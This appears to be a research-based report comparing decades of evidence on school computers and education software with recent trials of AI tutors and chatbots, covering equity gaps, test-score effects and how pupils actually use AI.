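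Pupils also used the computers in different ways. Low achievers were more likely to get drill and practice, and less likely to use computers for reasoning and solving problems. Teachers' choice was understandable, since a child who can't yet multiply needs practice. But it meant that buying more computers for poor schools would not necessarily lead their pupils to learn the same things with them as pupils elsewhere.

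Later research confirmed this. Warschauer, Knobel and Stone (2004), in *Technology and Equity in Schooling*, compared high schools in rich and poor parts of California that had similar numbers of pupils per computer. The poorer schools had less consistent support for teachers, fewer pupils who could rely on a computer at home, and more pressure to raise test scores.

Homework widened the gap because it depended on whether the family owned a computer. Becker found that the wealthier a school's pupils were, the more of them did classwork on a computer outside school. The correlation was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was only 0.14 for computer work done at school but outside lessons.

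### What teachers do with AI

Teachers have taken up AI quickly. A survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, found that 85% of teachers used it in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from their school (GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026)). *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), a National Parents Union campaign page, gives lower figures of 60% using AI and 18% trained. The 18% figure may be closer to what most people mean by training, since the "information" counted in the first survey could include a leaflet or a staff email.

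Despite educators' general lack of training, 83% of those surveyed in a July 2026 poll for IBM felt prepared to teach AI literacy (Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026)). The sample included administrators as well as teachers, and IBM sells AI, but the confidence is striking because experts have yet to show what works in teaching the subject.

It is harder to say what teachers use AI for, because a teacher who tried a chatbot once and one who uses it daily both count as users. Teachers at the union workshop in New York used it to write lesson plans and emails to parents. The teachers Becker studied in 1998 used their computers mostly for the same kind of work: handouts, lesson plans and grades.

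In MIT News' *On technology in schools, think evolution, not revolution*, Justin Reich says that teachers first use a new technology to do what they were already doing, and that better methods come only after a lot of practice and failed attempts. Reich and a colleague, Jesse Dukes, have been asking teachers and pupils what they do with AI, and so far have found teachers fitting it into their work in modest ways.

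### What pupils do with AI

Reich thinks pupils mainly use AI to do their homework. Surveys by RAND, a research organisation, found that the share of students who used it for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December (MeriTalk). They looked up answers, asked for explanations, brainstormed and revised their writing. Two-thirds of students thought using AI for schoolwork harmed critical thinking, as did 60% of those who used it (eSchool News (2026)).

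Surveys disagree about how common editing is. Pew Research Center found that research was the most common school use and editing the least common (Fortune (2026)), while the AI Index put editing almost level with finding sources. Editing is also hard to define, because a pupil who pastes in an essay and asks for a better one might call this editing when a teacher might call it cheating.

Some parents don't know that their teenagers use chatbots. Pew found that 64% of teenagers used them, but only 51% of parents thought their own child did.

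Family income matters again, even though many chatbots are free. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, a RAND report by Diliberti and Heather Schwartz (2026), draws on surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teenagers. Higher-income parents use AI more and are more likely to encourage their teenagers to use it. According to the report, this is contributing to a gap in how much teenagers use AI for schoolwork. Teenagers seem to take in what their parents tell them about AI (Prothero, 2026, *Do Parents Encourage Kids to Use AI for Schoolwork?*).

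CRPE, an education research centre, describes another survey in which just over 40% of the highest-income parents said their teenagers had used AI for school, compared with 19% of the lowest-income parents. The gap had doubled in a year, from 12 percentage points to 24. Since many parents don't know what their children do with chatbots, part of the gap may come from differences in what parents notice.

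The racial gap in use seems to have reversed. Black pupils used school computers less than white pupils in the 1980s, but Pew found that Black and Hispanic teenagers rely on chatbots for schoolwork more than others do (Caldwell, 2026, *New study reveals how dependent Black and Hispanic teens are on AI*).

Whether pupils benefit from using AI more depends on what they do with it. Diliberti and Schwartz worry that pupils who use it less could fall behind. Reich agrees that nearly every educational technology has benefited the affluent most, but he also thinks that using AI for homework is probably bad for learning on balance. If so, some low-income pupils may be better off using it less. The experience with computers suggests asking which pupils get AI tutoring that makes them think and which get AI that does their work for them, a difference that surveys don't measure if they only count users.

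### Are pupils an exception to the rule?

Reich's rule about teachers also fits pupils well. A teenager who asks a chatbot for an essay is using a new tool for the old purpose of getting homework done.

Cuban's explanation of low use fits chatbots much less well, because it assumes that teachers control whether pupils use the technology. A teacher at Las Montañas in 1998 who saw no point in computers could choose not to book the laboratory. Even at home, pupils' computer use largely depended on what teachers assigned. Becker found that pupils did the most computer work outside class for teachers who wanted them to present something to an audience, and less for those who wanted them to practise skills. Today, even teachers who ignore chatbots have to mark work that chatbots wrote.

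Pupils had brought their own technology into school before. Researchers studying a high school full of teenagers with smartphones and similar devices found a "digital disconnect" between the pupils and a school that still ran on bells, paper tests and rows of seats (NEPC). The school could carry on much as before because the devices distracted pupils but could not write their essays.

Teachers still have some influence over how pupils use AI. In Britebound's 2026 survey of 3,000 pupils in grades 7 to 12, *Teens and the AI Future*, pupils who got more encouragement from their teachers were more likely to use AI for learning. That may be partly because keen teachers and keen pupils tend to be in the same schools.

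Chatbots may also be changing lessons in a way that computers seldom did. Reich suspects that teachers now have pupils do more of their writing in class, where a chatbot can't do it for them. Nobody bought AI to encourage in-class writing, which is much older than the computer. It also leaves less time for other classwork, since an essay that pupils used to write at home can fill a 50-minute lesson.

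## Did school computers raise test scores?

On average, putting computers into schools has done little to raise test scores. That would have surprised many people in the 1980s, because small experiments had been finding for years that pupils learned more when a computer did some of the teaching. Most of those experiments tested a particular set of lessons. Later studies were larger and often measured the effect of giving computers to whole school systems.

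### The encouraging early experiments

Chen-Lin Kulik and James Kulik of the University of Michigan did more than anyone to collect the early results. They used meta-analysis, which averages the effect sizes from many experiments. If pupils using a spelling program beat their comparison class by 0.5 standard deviations (SD), and pupils using an algebra program beat theirs by 0.1 SD, the average effect is 0.3 SD.

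*Effectiveness of computer-based education in elementary schools* (Kulik, Kulik and Bangert-Drowns, 1985) included 28 studies of computer-assisted instruction. The average gain was 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 68th. *Effectiveness of Computer-Based Instruction* (Kulik and Kulik, 1991) combined 254 experiments on learners of all ages. The average gain was 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move a learner from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

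Many readers took this as good news. *Effectiveness of Technology in Schools*, a summary for school librarians, equated 0.30 SD with about three months of extra progress and reported that 94% of the statistically significant differences favoured computers. By the mid-1990s the claims were much bolder. The American Prospect quoted a report by President Clinton's advisory council on information infrastructure, which cited "gains of 80 percent for reading and 90 percent for math" among low achievers. The magazine's writer was keen on new technology in schools but added, "I would not stake my life on these numbers." It is hard to know what the percentages measure.

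The Kuliks' own results were reason for caution. Experiments that lasted a few weeks found larger gains than longer ones, perhaps because pupils work harder while a computer is still a novelty. Gains were also larger when different teachers taught the two classes than when one teacher taught both, possibly because teachers who volunteer to try new software are better teachers. Published studies reported larger gains than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals were more likely to accept successful experiments. The 94% figure has a similar weakness, because it leaves out every experiment that found no clear difference.

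When reviewers accepted only better experiments, they found smaller gains. Best Evidence (2021) summarises a review of technology for teaching reading that applied strict standards and kept 84 studies with more than 60,000 pupils. The average gain was 0.16 SD. For supplementary computer-assisted instruction, the kind schools had mostly bought, it was only 0.11 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Within the review, better studies also found smaller gains. The review covered only reading, which may account for part of the difference from the Kuliks' figures.

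### Was it the computer or the lesson?

Richard Clark, an educational psychologist at the University of Southern California, argued in 1983 that people were misreading even the good results. He said that a computer or television delivers teaching but does not affect how much pupils learn from it, just as a grocery truck delivers food but does not affect anyone's nutrition. In his view, pupils learn from the teaching method, which could be delivered in other ways.

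Suppose a company spends months on a computer lesson about fractions, choosing examples, arranging them from easy to hard and writing a response to each common mistake. The comparison class gets a lesson its teacher planned the night before. If the computer class does better, the extra preparation could explain the whole difference, and an equally careful workbook might have worked just as well. Clark's best evidence came from the Kuliks' work on college courses, where the computer's advantage shrank to very little when the same person prepared both versions.

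Clark later proposed that anyone who credits a medium with a gain should ask whether a different medium could have produced the same gain. If so, the medium was not the cause, and a school should pick whichever is cheaper.

Robert Kozma replied in the early 1990s that method and medium are not always separable, because some methods depend on what a particular medium can do. In one of his examples, pupils use a program to push an object around the screen and find that it keeps moving after they stop pushing. The program lets them try out a wrong idea about motion and watch it fail, which they can't do by reading about Newton's first law in a textbook. Clark thought a substitute was always possible. In this case, a teacher might use a real object on a nearly frictionless surface.

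Clark is probably right in principle, but schools have limited budgets. Thirty tutors could give thirty children separate exercises and correct each answer immediately. One teacher can't do that for a whole class, but a computer might. Clark accepted that media could make teaching cheaper or faster, so he and Kozma disagree less than it first appears. Neither expected a computer to help much unless the lesson on it was well designed.

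### Why pupils with computers had higher scores

Better-off pupils were more likely to have computers, so simply comparing pupils with and without them can show a large benefit even if computers have no effect.

Imagine 100 well-off pupils who average 550 points on a test and 100 poorer pupils who average 450. Computers have no effect on scores, but 80 of the well-off pupils have one at home, compared with 30 of the poorer pupils. The 110 pupils with a computer will average about 523 points and the 90 without one about 472. This gap of roughly 50 points comes entirely from family background, and it disappears if researchers compare pupils only within each group.

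Fuchs and Woessmann (2004), in *Computers and Student Learning*, made this kind of comparison using the 2000 results of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The data came from 31 countries and covered about 97,000 pupils in mathematics and 174,000 in reading. Fuchs and Woessmann first compared raw scores, then adjusted for dozens of other differences, including parents' education and jobs, the number of books at home, class size and country.

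| Comparison in mathematics | Raw difference | Difference after all adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| One computer at home, against none | +22.7 points | −5.9 points |
| More than one computer at home, against none | +29.5 points | −13.9 points |
| School with a serious shortage of computers, against one with a slight or moderate shortage | −40.7 points | −1.6 points (not statistically significant) |

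One standard deviation on this test is about 100 points, and ninth and tenth graders differed by about 30, so before the adjustments, having several computers at home appeared to be worth nearly a year of school. After the adjustments, pupils with several computers did slightly worse than similar pupils with none. Schools that were short of computers usually lacked other resources too, and once Fuchs and Woessmann accounted for those resources and pupils' backgrounds, the shortage of computers was no longer linked to scores.

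How pupils used a home computer seemed to matter. Those who had internet access or regularly used email and the web scored a little higher than similar pupils who didn't. Fuchs and Woessmann suspected that many of the others were mostly playing games.

At school, pupils who used computers several times a week scored 6.3 points lower in mathematics than those who used them between a few times a year and several times a month. Pupils who hardly ever used them also scored slightly lower than this middle group. Frequent use might have crowded out better teaching, but Fuchs and Woessmann warned that their results were still correlations, because teachers decide which pupils use computers. They thought it unlikely that weaker pupils would be the heaviest users. In American schools, though, low achievers were the most likely to get computer drill, and they would have scored lower even if the drill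 was helping them.

A year later, Berger's (2005) Education Week opinion piece, *Thomas Edison's Crystal Ball*, left out this warning and told readers that pupils who used school computers several times a week did worse "as a result". Berger was right to be suspicious of enthusiasts who relied on pupils' testimonials, but made the same mistake as people who had credited computers with the higher scores of richer children.

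### Israel's lottery money

In 1994 the Israeli State Lottery began paying for a programme called Tomorrow-98, which put 35,000 computers into 905 schools in three years. It aimed for one computer for every ten pupils and also paid for software and teacher training. Angrist and Lavy used the programme to estimate how computers affected test scores in *New Evidence on Classroom Computers and Pupil Learning* (2002).

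Each town ranked its schools by how well they could use the computers, and the education ministry went down the list until the town's share ran out. Because the schools were not chosen at random, those that got computers early might have differed from the others in ways that also affected test scores.

Angrist and Lavy reduced this problem by comparing only schools that had applied, and by adjusting for pupils' backgrounds and each school's 1991 test scores. They got nearly the same estimates when they compared schools that had the computers by the June 1996 tests with schools that got them later. Differences between winners and losers could not explain the estimates from this second comparison, because all the schools in it eventually won the money.

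In fourth grade, teachers in the schools with new computers used software in lessons more often, and their pupils scored 0.2 to 0.25 SD lower in mathematics than pupils in other schools. On that test, this meant 4 or 5 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. Fourth-grade Hebrew scores were slightly lower too, but the difference was not statistically significant. In eighth grade, the computers barely changed how teachers taught, and scores did not change significantly either. Scores fell most clearly where teaching had changed most, which makes it more likely that the new way of teaching caused the fall.

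The size of the loss is much less certain. Only about a sixth of the fourth graders in the mathematics comparison attended schools with the new computers. The lower estimate, 0.2 SD, has a margin of error of roughly 0.17 either way, so the true loss could have been tiny. The computers had been in the schools for only about a year on average, which may have been long enough to disrupt lessons but too short for teachers to learn to use them well. The tests did not measure computer skills, which pupils may well have gained.

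Even if the computers had no effect on scores, they cost a lot. A typical school received about 40 at $3,000 each, or $120,000 in total, enough to pay up to four Israeli teachers for a year. If computers lose a quarter of their value annually, each school was giving up roughly one teacher every year. Angrist and Lavy's earlier research had found that smaller classes and more teacher training raised scores, and they concluded that Israel would have done better to spend the money on measures like these.

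### Cheaper internet in California

The federal E-Rate programme began subsidising American schools' internet connections in 1998. It paid 20% to 90% of the cost, with the largest discounts going to poor schools. Researchers could therefore test whether schools with bigger discounts bought more internet access and whether their pupils then did better.

California was the best state for studying the subsidy's effects because it had 13% of the country's public-school pupils and, according to Education Next's *World Wide Wonder*, was the only state with full records of school computers and internet access from before the subsidy. Goolsbee and Guryan (2006), in *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, found that by the 2000–01 school year the subsidy had produced about 68% more connected classrooms per teacher than schools would otherwise have had. They found no significant effect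 on any of several test scores.

The subsidy clearly succeeded in connecting classrooms. But Goolsbee and Guryan could see only whether a classroom had a connection, not how anyone used it, and in 2001 many teachers had only just got one. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank critical of the programme's cost, quotes their finding of "no evidence whatsoever" that subsidised schools learned over time to use the internet to raise scores, though the quoted sentence begins "at least in the short run".

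A later study in North Carolina covered a longer period of the E-Rate programme and found that the money had "no real impact" on SAT scores, according to the John Locke Foundation, another think tank that favours limited government. The SAT is a university entrance test, so the study could not show what happened to younger pupils or to those who never took it. Both think tanks had political reasons to like these findings, but neither carried out the research.

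### A federal trial of the software itself

The Israeli and Californian studies tested the effect of supplying equipment, so enthusiasts could reasonably object that schools also needed good software. Congress asked the Department of Education, in the No Child Left Behind Act, to find out whether educational technology worked, and the department commissioned a large randomised trial of reading and mathematics software.

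*Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) reports on a trial of 16 products that the US Department of Education chose from 160 submissions. All 16 had some earlier evidence of success, and 12 had won awards or nominations. The researchers recruited 439 volunteer teachers in 132 schools, many in poor areas, and randomly chose which teachers in each school would use a product. The others taught as usual, with whatever software they already had. More than 9,000 pupils took tests in the autumn of 2004 and the following spring.

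The products made no significant difference in any of the four groups. The final scores in the table come from a follow-up report, *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009). Except in algebra, the scores are on a scale where the national average is 50.

| Group | Hours on the software in the year | Licence fee per pupil | Score with software | Score without |
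|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade reading | About 30 | $100 | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Fourth-grade reading | 7 for one product, 20 for another | $96 | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Sixth-grade mathematics | 17 | $18 | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| Algebra (percentage correct) | 15 | $15 | 37.3 | 38.1 |

The largest gap, 1.4 points in sixth-grade mathematics, is only about 0.07 SD, since one SD on that scale is roughly 21 points.

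These classrooms did change. Pupils spent more time working on their own, and teachers spent less time lecturing and more time helping individuals, as many reformers had hoped would happen with computers. Nearly all the teachers wanted to keep using the products, but their satisfaction was evidently a poor guide to whether pupils were learning more.

The most obvious objection is that pupils used the software too little. In most groups it took up about a tenth of the time for the subject, and even an excellent program may not do much in 15 hours. Dynarski and colleagues deliberately let teachers use the products as they saw fit. The trial therefore tested what a district would get if it bought good software and had its teachers trained, rather than what the software could do under ideal conditions. That makes the results more useful to a district deciding whether to buy.

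Another objection was that teachers needed a year's practice with the software. The follow-up tested this with the 115 teachers who stayed in the study and taught a new set of pupils. The software's effect improved in the second year in algebra, got worse in sixth-grade mathematics, and did not change significantly in reading. First graders' time on the software fell from about 43 hours to 20, even though their teachers now had a year's experience with it. Only about a quarter of the original teachers took part, and they may not have been typical.

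The follow-up also reported results for ten products separately. One, a fourth-grade reading program called LeapTrack, had a statistically significant benefit of nearly 2 points, or about 0.09 SD. But with ten products, there was roughly a 40% chance that at least one would appear to have a significant effect, good or bad, even if none had any. The results for single products were also imprecise. Larson Pre-Algebra, a sixth-grade program, could have had any effect from slight harm to a useful gain of 0.27 SD.

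### Mindspark in Delhi

The most impressive result comes from a trial of Mindspark in Delhi. Mindspark is a computer program that tests what a pupil can do, sets exercises at that level, and adjusts them as the pupil improves. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian tested it at after-school centres for pupils in grades six to nine from poor parts of the city. The sample was 619 pupils, according to *Disrupting Education*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. This time there was a real lottery, and the winners got vouchers that covered the cost.

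*Disrupting Education* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) found that after four and a half months, the winners scored 0.37 SD higher in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than the losers. The mathematics gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 64th, and is more than three times the 0.11 SD that the strict review found for supplementary reading software.

Pupils in this part of Delhi were several grades behind their enrolled grade, and Muralidharan and colleagues found that the gap grew with every grade. An eighth grader might sit through algebra lessons without being able to divide. The teacher had to cover the eighth-grade textbook, and couldn't have written a separate lesson for each child anyway. Mindspark could give that pupil division problems and give algebra to someone at the next computer. Strong and weak pupils gained about the same amount in absolute terms,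 but this made a much greater difference to the weak ones, who were learning almost nothing from ordinary school.

The pupils also got a lot of extra teaching. Each 90-minute session was split evenly between the computer and a small group with a teaching assistant. Muralidharan and colleagues estimated that 90 days of attendance would raise mathematics scores by 0.6 SD. At that rate, the average gain of 0.37 SD corresponds to about 55 days, or just over 80 hours of extra teaching, roughly 40 of them at the computer. Pupils in the federal trial typically spent between 5 and 30 hours on their software over a school year, mostly during normal lessons.

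The lottery compared the whole package with no extra teaching, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the software. Longer hours and small groups could explain some of it. Extra time alone probably doesn't explain all of it. The researchers pointed to another trial of after-school tutoring in Delhi, where pupils who got extra lessons at their official grade level learned no more than others. A cleaner test would give both groups the same hours and assistants, but adapt the exercises to each pupil in only one group.

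Gains may also be smaller elsewhere. Families had to apply, so the pupils were probably keener than average, and many were so far behind that almost any teaching at the right level might have helped. Chicago Policy Review's *Digital Tutoring Could Deliver a Tailored Education for Every Child* adds that poor families may not be able or willing to pay for such a programme. It was also unclear whether Mindspark could work on a much larger scale, or replace ordinary lessons as well as supplement them.

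### Machines and programmes

Muralidharan says in VoxDev's *How technology can drive student performance* that it is a mistake to generalise about education technology, because its effect depends on how it is used. The studies support this. Governments that supplied computers or internet connections and left schools to work out how to use them did not raise test scores. Israel also provided software and training, but teachers still had to fit the computers into their existing lessons. The children in Delhi got a complete programme of instruction, with set hours, staff and exercises, and the computer was only one part of it.

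The federal trial shows that buying software does not by itself give a school a teaching programme. The products tested came with lessons, exercises and teacher training. They also had earlier evidence of success, much of it supplied by their makers, but that evidence did not reliably predict how they would do in schools that were free to use them for 15 hours a year. A school therefore needs to know whether a programme has raised scores in an independent trial, and whether the school can give its pupils as much time and help as pupils got in that trial.

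Cognitive Tutor, an algebra course that combines software with ordinary lessons, shows how much conditions can matter. In the federal trial, pupils who used it scored slightly lower than those who didn't, but not significantly. A later RAND trial in 147 schools found no benefit in the first year but a gain of about 0.2 SD in high schools in the second. Teachers may have needed the first year to learn how to run the course, which would fit the federal trial, where algebra results improved for teachers who stayed in the study.

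Reviews of the trials reached similar conclusions. Maya Escueta and colleagues, who reviewed the experimental evidence in 2020, found that giving pupils computers or internet access generally did little to improve their results, whereas computer-assisted learning was often effective, particularly in mathematics. Even Vander Ark, a longtime advocate of education technology, cites a review in *Unfulfilled Promise*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, that found technology had mostly failed to improve learning, with some positive results from mathematics software, including Cognitive Tutor.

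Software may help more with mathematics because a program can easily check whether an answer is right and select the next step to practise, but it is harder to program it to identify why a child has misunderstood a paragraph. Mindspark's gain was smaller in Hindi than in mathematics, which fits this explanation, though the Hindi gain was still larger than those from most American reading software.

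Vander Ark thinks the main reason American scores did not rise is that schools hardly used the software they bought. One survey found that schools used only 16% of their software licences as intended, and another study found that 67% of products went unused. But more use might not have helped, since the federal trial found no clear link between hours of use and results in most groups.

American schools also had a reason to avoid the feature that seems to have worked in Delhi. After 2001, federal law required annual tests of whether pupils had reached the standard for their grade. A sixth grader who advanced from third-grade to fifth-grade mathematics in a year would still have failed. According to Vander Ark, companies responded by repackaging their adaptive programs into grade-level bundles.

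## Do AI tutors and chatbots help pupils learn?

Very little of the research on AI in schools shows whether pupils learn more. By October 2025, Stanford University's AI Hub for Education had collected more than 800 papers on the subject. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, judged that only 20 gave strong causal evidence. None of the 20 was a high-quality causal study of American school pupils using AI.

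The evidence has grown quickly since. In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the review with papers published up to June, which brought the total to 52. Five of the new papers covered American pupils, but only two were randomised trials, and one of those had just 58 participants. In most of the other new papers, the participants were university students.

*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 reviews that averaged the results of many experiments on AI in education. All 39 favoured AI, but the auditors found serious flaws in them. Early experiments on school computers also showed a large average gain, which shrank when reviewers left out the weaker studies. A few good trials are therefore better evidence than a long list of averages.

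### Pupils had an AI tutor and rarely asked it anything

The largest and longest trial in ordinary schools tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor from Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online lessons and exercises. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and is supposed to withhold answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. In those grades, pupils who were behind in mathematics spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo one click away. In the other grades, pupils kept their usual remedial sessions, in which most schools used other mathematics software.

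Both groups had the same remedial sessions on the timetable, so extra lessons can't explain a difference in scores. The grades with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 SD more over a school year, and about 0.08 SD in the second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, focuses on a larger figure of 0.14 SD, the estimated gain for a pupil who took part for the whole of the second year. Oreopoulos and Low got this figure by dividing the second year's average gain by the share of pupils still in remedial sessions, about 61%. It is a fair estimate of the programme's effect on pupils who stayed, but a district deciding whether to adopt it should expect a result closer to the average gain, because some of its pupils will leave the sessions too.

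The AI may have had little to do with either number. Pupils gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice, which is within the range of 0.005 to 0.009 that earlier research found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. One possible reason is that pupils didn't use the AI much. According to message records from the second year, 96% of them tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

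Their messages were mostly very short:

| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Something off the subject, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The number of bare answers is hard to interpret, because a tutor that keeps asking questions will get many of them. But only about one in seven messages from pupils showed the kind of thinking that tutoring is meant to encourage.

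A companion experiment by Oreopoulos and other colleagues better isolated the effect of the AI. Almost 7,000 pupils in 20 American middle schools practised mathematics on the same program, and a randomly chosen group also got an AI tutor. This is the larger of the two randomised trials that Walker and colleagues added for American pupils. Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly, so they answered fewer questions, and their overall results on a later test were not significantly better. However, the experiment lasted only one class period, which gave the tutor very little time to make a difference.

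Other researchers couldn't get pupils to use an AI tutor enough to test it. In two school districts, young children were supposed to spend two 30-minute sessions a week with an AI reading tutor. According to LA School Report, they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Robinson, one of the researchers, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that the children had used the tutor far too little to show whether AI tutoring works.

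Only a small share of pupils tend to use educational software as much as its makers recommend, which researchers call the "five-percent problem". *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a partial exception, a mathematics website called Goblins with an AI tutor that talks aloud through a cartoon of the pupil's own teacher. Half of the 6,000 middle-school pupils who had it in Deer Valley, Arizona, solved at least two problems a week, and these pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less. Nobody assigned them to use it more, so they may have been keener on mathematics. Only 6% of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week.

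### How practice marks can rise while exam marks fall

Pupils lose little by ignoring an AI tutor. It would be more worrying if using AI a lot made them learn less. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this possibility with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023.

The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, pupils practised on their own, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem used the same idea as one of the practice problems. Only the practice differed between classes, which had one of the following:

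- the textbook and the pupils' own notes;
- a plain chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 model and worked much like ChatGPT;
- a guarded chatbot using the same model, with teachers' solutions and lists of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results. The table shows them as marks out of 100, with each chatbot's estimated effect added to the textbook group's average.

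| Group | Practice mark | Exam mark, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils who used the plain chatbot scored 13.7 points (48%) higher in practice than the textbook group, which averaged 28.4. On the exam, they scored 5.4 points (17%) lower than the textbook group's average of 32.1. That is a drop of about 0.2 standard deviations (one standard deviation was 27.7 points), enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

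The two marks moved in opposite directions because the practice mark measured what pupils could do with the chatbot, while the exam mark measured what they could do alone. Suppose a pupil without a chatbot tries ten practice problems, gets three right and learns a little from most of them. With the plain chatbot, the same pupil might ask for all ten answers and hand in four or five correct ones. This would raise the practice mark, but the pupil would start the exam without having practised.

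The pupils' messages fit this explanation. Their most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" Practice counted towards their grades, so asking for the answer was a sensible way to get marks.

Bastani and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that the chatbot had taught pupils mistakes. It gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51% of the time. But when they compared problems, they found that its reasoning errors lowered practice marks and had no clear effect on marks for the matching exam problems. They concluded that the main cause was pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch".

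A pupil who gets hints instead of an answer has to do more of the reasoning. Suppose the problem is how many groups of three a teacher can pick from eight pupils. The plain chatbot may reply "56", while the guarded one might ask whether the order of picking matters. The pupil then has to realise that 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 counts every group six times and divide by six, which is the step they will need to remember in the exam.

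The guarded chatbot avoided most of the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils with a textbook. Allowing for chance, its true effect could range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. Pupils who used the guarded chatbot thought they had done significantly better in the exam, and those who used the plain one did not notice that they had done worse.

Ordinary chatbot use outside experiments seems to do similar harm. Walker and colleagues summarise a study by Rismanchian and others of 3.2 million records from ALEKS, a mathematics program used from fifth grade to college. The study compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students working unsupervised spent less time on the text problems. In supervised tests, their odds of getting text problems right fell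 by about 25% relative to graph problems. For students who had been getting 70% right, that would mean a fall to about 64%. Students were not randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, but it is hard to think of another reason why results on the two kinds of problem would have diverged at that time.

Adults can learn more when they study with AI. In Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 211 American undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, some with ordinary chatbots and some without AI. Those who had used AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and kept a smaller lead a week later. The gains lasted for students who had AI explain things, but faded for those who had it write for them. Because students chose how to use AI, those who asked for explanations may already have been better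 learners.

Full answers can help more than hints. In another trial in the Stanford update, 199 American college students got AI feedback on their work. Those who immediately saw the correct answer with an explanation scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. Perhaps a full explanation does little harm after a real attempt, whereas the Turkish pupils could ask for the answer before trying. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help matters more than whether the chatbot is sold as educational.

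### What did researchers compare the AI with?

In the Turkey and Tennessee trials, the pupils without AI had about the same amount of time and a decent alternative, and those with AI did only slightly better, the same or worse. Other trials have found larger gains. Walker and colleagues summarise most of those in the table.

| Trial | Who took part | With AI | Without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
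| Harvard physics | Undergraduates, two lessons | A tutor built for the course | An active class on the same material | About twice the learning gain |
| Tutor CoPilot, US | 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, two months | Human tutors who got AI suggestions | Human tutors alone | 4 points more pupils mastered the topic |
| Eedi, UK | 165 pupils aged 13–15, seven weeks | AI messages that a human tutor checked | Human tutors alone | 5.5 points more right answers on the next topic |
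| Sierra Leone | 1,423 pupils in grades 7–8, eight weeks | Google's Gemini in half of mathematics lessons | Normal lessons | 0.26 SD higher |
| Taiwan | 770 high-school pupils, five months | An AI tutor, and problems in an order chosen for each pupil | The same AI tutor, problems in a fixed order | 0.15 SD higher |

The Harvard result is the most impressive, because Kestin and colleagues compared their tutor with good teaching. Each student had one lesson with the AI and one in a class where students solved problems together. The website Live in the Future reports that the 194 students needed 49 minutes with the AI and 60 in class, so extra time doesn't explain the gain. But the test came immediately after each lesson, and Harvard physics students are unusually good at studying alone. The tutor was also very different from an ordinary chatbot. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026)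 describes it as "content-rich", with prompts the researchers had carefully engineered for the course.

Tutor CoPilot gives its suggestions to human tutors during a session, so the pupil still deals with a person. It helped most when the tutor had little experience. An inexperienced tutor may just correct a wrong answer, but a suggested question can prompt them to find out what the pupil was thinking. The Stanford reviewers included the Tutor CoPilot study in the first 20 papers as a study of educators, not of American pupils using AI.

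The Eedi trial came closest to testing whether AI can replace a human tutor. Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, reported it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). When pupils answered a question wrongly, they got either a prewritten hint or an online chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted them for a human to approve or change.

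More than 90% of pupils got the question right on their second try after a chat with an AI or human tutor, compared with 65% after a written hint. On the first question of the next topic, pupils answered correctly 66% of the time after AI chats, 61% after human chats and 56% after hints. The gap between AI and human tutors could range from 1 point in the humans' favour to 12 points in the AI's. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI drafts were about as good as a tutor's own messages, and weaker evidence that they were better.

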